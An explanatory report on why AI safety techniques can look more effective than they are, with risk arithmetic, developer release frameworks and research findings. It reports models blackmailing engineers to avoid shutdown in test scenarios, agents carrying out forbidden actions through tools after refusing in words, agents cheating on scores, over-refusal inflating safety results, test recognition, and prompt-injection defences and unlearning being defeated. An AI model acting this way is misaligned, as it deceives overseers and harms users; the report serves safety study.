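# Safety techniques that look more effective than they are, and their effect on risk when AI developers compete

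## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Safety techniques are the methods that companies use to keep their advanced AI systems from doing harm. Companies train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, monitor the model when it works on its own, and test it before customers get it. Safety researchers worry most about catastrophic harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against its developer's wishes in a way that nobody can undo.

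A safety technique normally lowers risk, but it can raise overall risk even while making any given system safer. This can happen when developers overestimate the technique and release a system they would otherwise have held back. The danger from that system may be larger than the danger the technique removed, and other developers may then hurry their own releases.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) set out much of this reasoning for governments and foundations that fund safety research. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, and describe several ways in which work on it could backfire. One is a false sense of security. Another is the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for everyone else. They argue from mechanisms and single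 cases, and do not measure how often either problem occurs. They expect that, with good precautions, alignment work would be highly beneficial overall.

### From a cheap technique to a rival's response

The argument has five steps. A developer adopts a cheap technique, and the technique does well in tests. Because of the results, the people who decide on release lower their estimate of the risk. They then release a stronger system, or one that works with less supervision, and rivals respond.

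A "cheap" technique is one that takes little money, causes little delay and barely reduces performance. Some techniques use a lot of computing power. OpenAI added monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of that monitoring at about 20%. Other techniques take time. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Performance suffers when a filter slows the model's answers or blocks harmless ones. In October 2024, Anthropic published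 a proposal to run its heaviest checks after the model had answered, so that users would not have to wait.

A cheap technique that works is fine, but cheapness matters to the argument for two reasons. A developer in a hurry will try cheap techniques before expensive ones, and, as Guest and colleagues remark in a footnote, work that appears to help may be easier or cheaper than work that really does.

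Tests are a weaker basis for beliefs about safety for AI than for most products. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, for which a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one. If researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deception or at working out when they would catch it. The last two possibilities are a greater concern when a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested, because this may change how it behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common in Anthropic's models than the company believes.

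The belief that matters is the one held by the people with a say over release. Guest and colleagues include senior managers and regulators in this group, and point out that when a system's risks fall, its developer will feel comfortable using it in a wider range of situations. Developers face a similar decision earlier, when they choose whether to start or continue a training run, because a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe before release. Guest and colleagues also cite reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, declared a "code red" and turned sharply towards AI products after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The episode suggests how fast one release can change another company's plans, though it did not involve an overrated safety technique.

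### Actual and perceived risk reduction

Actual risk reduction, *a*, is the fraction of a system's catastrophic risk that a technique removes at a fixed level of capability and autonomy. Perceived risk reduction, *p*, is the fraction that the people deciding whether to release the system believe it removes. A technique is overrated when *p* is greater than *a*. Holding capability and autonomy fixed separates the technique's effect on one system from whatever the developer does next.

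*R* is the system's risk without the technique. Decision-makers perceive a risk of *R*(1 − *p*) with the technique, while the actual risk is *R*(1 − *a*). The developer releases the system whenever *R*(1 − *p*) is no greater than the deployment threshold, *T*.

Suppose a system has a 10% risk of catastrophe and its developer's threshold is 2%. The developer will release the system only if it believes the safety technique removes at least 80% of the risk. It believes the technique removes 90%, which would leave a 1% risk, so it releases the system. But the technique actually removes only 50%, so the real risk is 5%, which is five times what the developer thought it was accepting and two and a half times its threshold.

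The harm in this example requires both the technique and a mistaken view of how well it works. The technique halves the risk, so it is good by ordinary standards. But without it, or with an accurate view of it, the system would have stayed in the laboratory and the risk from release would have been zero.

It also requires the error to change the release decision, which happens only when *a* is below 1 − *T*/*R* and *p* is at or above that threshold, 80% with these numbers. If a technique removes 85% of the risk and its users believe it removes 95%, the developer releases the system either way, at a risk of 1.5%. If the system's risk were only 1.8% to begin with, the developer would have released it without the technique, so any real reduction makes the release safer. The example also holds the system fixed. A developer that can choose how strong a system to build may respond by degrees, and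 a separate formula describes that response.

### Honest error and safety-washing

A technique is overrated in this sense when people mistakenly believe it is more effective than it is. People often confuse this with safety-washing, where the developer knows the technique is less effective than it looks, and with risk compensation and the dangerous valley, where nobody has misjudged the technique. Guest and colleagues describe three routes to a false sense of security, which cover both mistakes and deceit.

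The simplest way for *p* to exceed *a* is for people to misjudge a particular system. The paper's example is a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the people judging it by video thought it had succeeded. Safeguards against misuse can fail in the same way if a developer believes they are sufficient until users find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round them. A footnote describes a related possibility, in which a developer stops a language model from giving advice on using viruses as weapons but forgets that the model will still help with other pathogens. The safeguard works as its designers intended, but *p* still exceeds *a* because *a* refers to the whole of the catastrophic risk.

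The second route is that a technique may nearly eliminate the danger from today's systems and then fail on later ones that are more capable or act more independently. Guest and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot (also known as Sydney), which misbehaved conspicuously in public. Microsoft could apparently have tamed it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft didn't, since the method would not necessarily have worked on more capable systems, and the visible failure taught many people about the problem without hurting many of them. This is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it depends on the failure having been mild. But the example isolates the error well, because *a* might have been high for Sydney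 itself, and everyone might have judged it correctly, but still held a false belief about Sydney's successors.

The remaining route is safety-washing, which means presenting work as a safety improvement chiefly to appear safe, much as a polluting company might advertise its environmental record. Suppose that the developer in the example knows its technique removes 50% of the risk but tells a regulator that it removes 90%. The regulator, which also has a limit of 2%, believes the risk is 1% and approves a system whose risk is 5%. Here the regulator is misled rather than the developer, so better information inside the company would not help. Guest and colleagues describe safety-washing as a possibility and do not accuse any company of it. The motives they mention include a better reputation and lighter regulation. Outsiders would have trouble spotting it because many techniques make a system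 both safer and more useful, so a developer that wanted only the usefulness can still truthfully say that its work improved safety.

### When the developer judges the risk correctly

If the technique in the example does remove 90% of the risk, and the developer knows this, the developer releases the system with a 1% risk. Suppose society as a whole would benefit from release only if the risk were 0.5% or less. The developer accepts a higher risk because it collects most of the profit and bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. The table again starts with a system whose risk is 10% without the technique, and varies only the technique's effectiveness, which everyone judges accurately.

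| Share of risk removed | Risk that remains | Developer (limit 2%) | Society (limit 0.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | holds back | would hold back |
| 80% | 2% | releases | would hold back |
| 90% | 1% | releases | would hold back |
| 95% | 0.5% | releases | would release |

The dangerous valley is the range from 80% up to, but not including, 95%. A real improvement from 50% to 90% leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back, even though society would have refused the release. A further improvement to 95% would make the release acceptable to society, so the valley is as much a reason to finish safety work as to be wary of it. More accurate tests would not help, because the developer has made no error. The reasoning depends on the gap between the two limits, and Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to estimate how much of the benefit and risk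 falls to developers.

The overrated technique in the earlier example lies outside the valley because it left a risk of 5%, and a well-informed developer would have refused to release at that level. But Guest and colleagues note that a developer may also enter the valley unwittingly. For example, a conscientious developer that has adopted society's 0.5% limit as its own might believe that its technique removes 96% of the risk when it actually removes 85%. It would then release a system with a 1.5% risk, believing that the risk was below the limit.

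Risk compensation is the broader habit of taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems to have become, safer. It doesn't require a false belief either. Without the technique, the developer with a 2% limit could release only systems that carried a risk of 2% or less. With a technique that really removes 90% of the risk, it can build and release a stronger system that would otherwise carry a 20% risk, which brings the remaining risk back to 2%. The developer has then used the whole safety gain to increase capability. That may be sensible if the people who benefit from the capability also bear the risk. Guest and colleagues class the developer's behaviour in the valley as an example of risk compensation. The two concepts overlap, but the valley also includes the harm that this behaviour causes other people.

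### How developers decide on release

The 2% in the example is a simplification. The frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic publish use thresholds based on levels of capability, described in words, and at each level the companies must judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI says that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Under this procedure, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's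 *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that the rating required.

Developers can release a model in stages or to only some users. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before public release, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back.

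Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. This report covers Anthropic's models together and must explain whether their benefits justify the remaining risks. The August report bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, so in practice *p* is the confidence that a few executives place in a case like this.

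One of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, shows how much judgement that takes. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. METR, which had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, while the system card for its newest model put that model below the threshold and called the assessment uncertain.

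These frameworks also take competitors into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite narrowed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it reserves the right to pause in other cases. It argues that a cautious company that stops alone may hand the lead to a reckless one. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by saying that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. In the terms of the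 example, a competitor's release can raise *T*. A system that would have been too dangerous at 5% in January may be acceptable at 5% in June, even if neither the technique nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

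## Techniques that fix what is tested and leave the rest

The people who decide on a release can't observe how much a technique actually reduces risk (*a*), so they base their estimate (*p*) mostly on test results. A technique that improves behaviour only in the test will raise *p* more than *a*, even if everyone is honest. Developers usually learn of a problem from a test or an incident, look for an easy change that makes it disappear, then rerun the same test. If the change dealt with the cause, behaviour should also improve in situations the test left out, but it often doesn't.

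### Safety training that covers only chat

Companies built much of their safety training around conversation, rewarding models for good answers to users' requests. They now sell the same models as agents, which run code, send messages and edit files over many steps with little supervision. A model that behaves well in conversation may still behave badly as an agent.

Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible, after considering whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools. In situations it didn't cover, the model apparently reverted to patterns from its original training text, which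 includes plenty of science fiction about AI systems that misbehave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

A model may refuse a harmful request in one format but not in another. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), researchers gave five models each harmful request as a plain chat prompt and in two versions that let the model use tools. The models refused 44–76% of the chat prompts but often failed to refuse the same requests in tool form, and larger models were not reliably better. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes agents that refuse in words but carry out the forbidden action through a tool call, so a developer that scored only the words would count those runs as successes.

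Safety training on chats can also remove misbehaviour there while leaving most of it in other settings. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), further safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the misbehaviour on chat-style tests, but some of it remained on some tests of agents, with 70% remaining in the worst of several results.

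Dubiński and colleagues ran experiments on a related problem called emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user might also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Several simple fixes seem to prevent this, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether they still work when a question resembles the bad training data.

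One technique is to dilute the bad training examples with harmless ones. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave none when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

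They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. Adding an instruction to format the answer like Python code raised the rate to 25.0%. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the mix lowered that rate only to 22.3%, so dilution did little to reduce the misalignment that did not show up on ordinary questions.

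Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 chats, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and the rate with the coding instruction had fallen to 0.41%. Earlier researchers, who applied no fix, got misaligned answers from GPT-4o 65% of the time when their prompts evoked coding. The remaining 0.41% is small, but an untouched GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and one bad answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

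Another fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question had a peculiar format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation brought this close to zero in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers gave those nine models the inoculating instruction again, the rate rose to nearly 100%. It was also substantial under an instruction that meant the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

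These were small training runs, and none used full reinforcement learning, which Anthropic does use. The problem also shrank when the training was more like Anthropic's. In one experiment, including the model's written reasoning in the training data helped reduce misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1% under the inoculating instruction. Dubiński and colleagues think all three fixes may still be worth using if developers know their limits. But someone who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess which words will bring the behaviour back.

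Developers can make the problem worse by training on the test. To stop the blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios much like those in their evaluation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the model also reasoned about its values in the transcripts, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. Anthropic used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

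### Knowledge that is hidden but not gone

Penalizing a warning sign can remove the sign without removing the behaviour. Similarly, training can hide a model's dangerous knowledge without removing it. Models learn facts about pathogens and hacking from their original training text. A developer can teach a model to refuse questions about them, or can try "unlearning", which is meant to remove the knowledge. Researchers often judge the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that can no longer answer these questions appears to have lost the knowledge.

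Several studies from 2024 undermined that reading. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarizes them as finding that a little targeted retraining often brought the knowledge back, and that much of it could still be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some methods damaged the model and made it produce nonsense without cleanly removing their target.

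Later work has explained some of these failures. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) points out that researchers often train an unlearning method on only one way of expressing a fact, such as question-and-answer pairs, and that the fact can survive in other wordings. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage too much else in the model. Researchers settle for less than removal partly because removal is difficult. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful, whereas a developer can suppress an output at almost any stage.

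Suppression can look better than unlearning in a test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared the two using TOFU, a benchmark built on invented people so that researchers know exactly what each model is supposed to forget. The researchers trained some models with unlearning methods and others with safety training that only taught them to refuse. The safety-trained models stopped producing the target keywords sooner. The researchers then trained all the models a little more, on text that resembled the forgotten material in sentence structure. The models that had only learned to refuse recovered nearly everything within a few steps. The unlearned models recovered some of it too, but consistently less, so a developer that tested only before this extra training would have picked the weaker technique.

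Facts about invented people are very different from the knowledge needed to build a weapon, and this attack works only for someone who can retrain the model. Hidden knowledge is therefore a bigger problem for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one that the developer keeps on its own servers. It is still a risk on those servers, because adversarial prompts may recover suppressed knowledge without retraining, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns. The survey reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, and it classifies most methods based on gradients, the usual way of adjusting weights, as suppression.

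*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports a method that resists reversal significantly better than its predecessors, and Anthropic has studied a different approach that confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules, which a developer can switch off. But the survey, published a year after MUDMAN, still describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge. Developers overrate these techniques when they take a model's failure to produce knowledge as proof that the knowledge is gone. A developer that knows its technique only suppresses knowledge can set *p* accordingly.

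### Defences tested against known attacks

Someone trying to misuse a model will look for the cases that its developer forgot to test. The attacker may be a user with a jailbreak, or an outsider who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else (a prompt injection). Developers have proposed many defences against both, and they commonly test them by replaying a fixed collection of old attacks, although real attackers change their approach when it fails. Replaying old attacks is cheap and easy to repeat, while large-scale testing by skilled people is expensive.

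*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences of several kinds, using attacks that adapted to each defence and had ample computing power. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the retest, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

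| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded in a fixed test | Attacks that succeeded in the retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | screens each input with a hidden task | close to none | all |

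The retesters measured the 1% figures themselves by running a benchmark's standard attacks. The fixed-test results for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from the original papers. Some defences did a little better. PIGuard, a separate model that screens inputs, let through 71% of attacks. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares the results, let through 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence on a selected subset of the scenarios. An automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on the same subset.

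Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching take little effort to adopt, even compared with other techniques in this field, because they only change the model's input text. A developer that took their 1% at face value would put *p* very high. The retest's 95% doesn't give *a* directly, because *a* depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with large resources, and they warn against comparing the defences with one another because the tests differed. They also think screening models are worth having, because these still stop careless or opportunistic attackers. But anyone trying to cause a catastrophe is likely to be persistent, so the retest is probably the better guide for the risks that matter most.

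Image classifiers had earlier failed in the same way. Researchers trained them to resist a fixed set of manipulated pictures, and they failed when an attacker made new ones. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers now evaluate language-model defences less well than they evaluated image defences a decade ago. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it first.

### A cheap technique that held up

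Cheap techniques can also fix more than their tests measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about half an hour on one graphics processor to train a small open model. At the paper's $4 per agent per hour, a full run on one problem would cost about $1,000 in model fees, plus the computing power for training.

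The agents' scores came from three to five benchmarks for each problem. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had covered:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. If a method covers 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, an ordinary average gives it about 60%, but the geometric mean gives it only 20%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

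The agents never saw the questions in these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also hid the existence of one further benchmark for each problem from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems. They then applied methods from the top of the rankings to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also ran an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model makes up scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up the scenarios and scored the worst thing that happened from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. In three-turn conversations, the best method for prompt injection cut the score from 8.7 to 2.1, while the best method for deception cut it only from 7.5 to 5.7. Results at other conversation lengths were also better than the baseline for almost every problem.

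So the methods improved behaviour that nobody had trained the models on, but Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to test the same underlying mechanism as the known ones. A fix for lying under pressure, for instance, did not have to stop a model from lying when told to. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The audits used new scenarios, but the paper reports no retest like the one that broke the twelve defences, in which an attacker works against the particular fix.

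The methods may also have made models worse at following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered the score on a standard test of this ability, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Those drops were within the margin of error, so the methods passed, but Chen and colleagues admit that their check can only rule out a collapse. The agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these was the method that the paper reports for any problem, though the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

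Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours and with roughly 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the result closest to commercial practice, and it suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can produce much of the effect of a large training programme, at least on the ten problems they measured. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that the result isn't evidence about alignment in general, but a developer could easily take it that way.

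### Breadth matters more than price

Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a single benchmark instead of several. For prompt injection, the agents' winning method worked well only on the benchmark they were working on, where it covered 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score. On two benchmarks that the agents had never seen, it covered 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second.

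A larger version of the experiment, with jailbreaks, gave the same result. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and on two of the three, a typical agent's best method closed more than two-thirds of the gap. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not worked on, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These methods cost about as much as the ones that generalized, so a technique's cost is a poor guide to whether it will generalize.

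The same is true of the blackmail experiments at Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues built a small set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model uses no tools and is never tempted to misbehave itself. Yet training on this set lowered misbehaviour on the original test as much as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. This is probably because the chats taught the reasons for acting well and gave the model little chance to memorize the test. The result also shows that training on chats can improve an agent's behaviour if the chats have the right content.

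A technique can also pass a safety test by making the model worse at its job. For example, a model that refuses every request will never help with a weapon. In the jailbreak experiment, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for making the model refuse too much covered 80.1% of the distance on one benchmark, against 28.6% for the methods they kept. This also happened when agents spent a week working on ten safety problems at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring method got 48 points but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed the refusal check got less than 22, so without the check the researchers would have reported more than twice the improvement.

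Testing on more benchmarks doesn't fully solve this problem. When Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the rankings, the middling ones did nearly as well as the top ones. This suggests that the last gains on the benchmarks added little or no safety, but the researchers treat the question as open because they audited only four methods for each of two problems. They also found that one method for reducing deception, which had scored slightly above zero on the benchmarks, left the model more deceptive than before.

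The best evidence that a technique addresses the cause of a problem is an improvement on a test that was not used to build or choose the technique. Tests easily lose this independence. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit, so for those methods they count only the Petri audit as an independent test. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, however, the agent was trying to improve Petri scores, so the 65%, which is a Petri score, does not come from an independent test.

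## Tests that report more safety than there is

Perceived risk reduction (*p*) can exceed actual risk reduction (*a*) even when a technique addresses the cause of a problem, because the measurement can be misleading. A safety score may rise because the model has become more capable, or because it can detect that it is being tested. Developers may pick the technique with the best score when that score was partly luck, or stop testing before they find the serious faults. Some of these errors can also make a technique look worse than it is.

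### Scores that rise with general capability

Many safety benchmarks are sets of questions, and a more capable model answers most kinds of question better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put them in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differed most. These weights are PC₁, and they give each model *i* a single number:

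capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by safety, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation). The correlation ranges from −100% (opposite order) to 100% (same order). The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they counted any correlation under 40% as low. In this table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

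| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
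| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to capability. A developer that trains a larger model can therefore expect better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA without doing any safety work. If it introduces a safety technique in the same model, it may credit the technique with the whole improvement. The researchers call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on one part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a measure of safety. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and its correlation with capability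 is 76.8%.

Testing the same model with and without the technique would avoid this error. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular, because image recognition researchers gradually stopped using measures that controlled for capability. They prefer measures that a developer can't improve through capability alone.

Their clearest example is calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better, and which is the sum of two averages:

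Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first average measures calibration. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model always claims to be certain and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident but gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first average.

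One objection is that capable models may really be safer. A model that understands its instructions causes fewer accidents, and users benefit from fewer falsehoods whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems are less prone to random accidents. But if a larger model would have improved anyway, the safety technique didn't cause the improvement, and researchers could do more good by working on problems that scale doesn't solve. The WMDP result suggests that greater capability also brings other dangers, because the more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This reply is persuasive for catastrophic risk, since a model can repeat fewer misconceptions than its predecessor and still be much more useful to a terrorist.

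The correlations come from models available by 2024, and companies have changed their training since. They also can't separate the effect of capability from that of other differences between the models, such as how much safety training each developer did. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since the benchmark might measure nothing useful.

Where the correlation is negative, developers can instead underrate a technique. If larger models tend to be more sycophantic, a technique that reduces sycophancy may show no improvement when a developer introduces it together with a larger model.

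Benchmarks can also encourage overconfidence by omitting some risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Only two tested for unforeseen risks, and only 72 specified which risks they did not cover. A developer whose model passed dozens of these benchmarks could still know little about new kinds of failure.

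Most of the benchmarks (166) relied on pass rates, which are easy to mistake for a measure of risk. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests in the self-harm category and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, the first category made up 0.05% of requests and the second 5.93%. By the formula, the model would fail to refuse about one request in 91,000 for self-harm and one in 111 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

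Even the adjusted figures don't account for severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm. One useful answer about a pathogen could matter more than thousands of crude ones, so a 98% refusal rate doesn't mean a technique has removed 98% of the catastrophic risk.

### Models that recognize a test

For some years, companies could argue that a model was safe because it wasn't capable of serious harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains why that argument was becoming harder to make. Once a model can do dangerous things, its developer has to show that it won't do them or that safeguards would stop it. Tests of what a model will do depend on the model behaving as it would with real users, and it may not if it can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

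In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three families of closed models (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest did best. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

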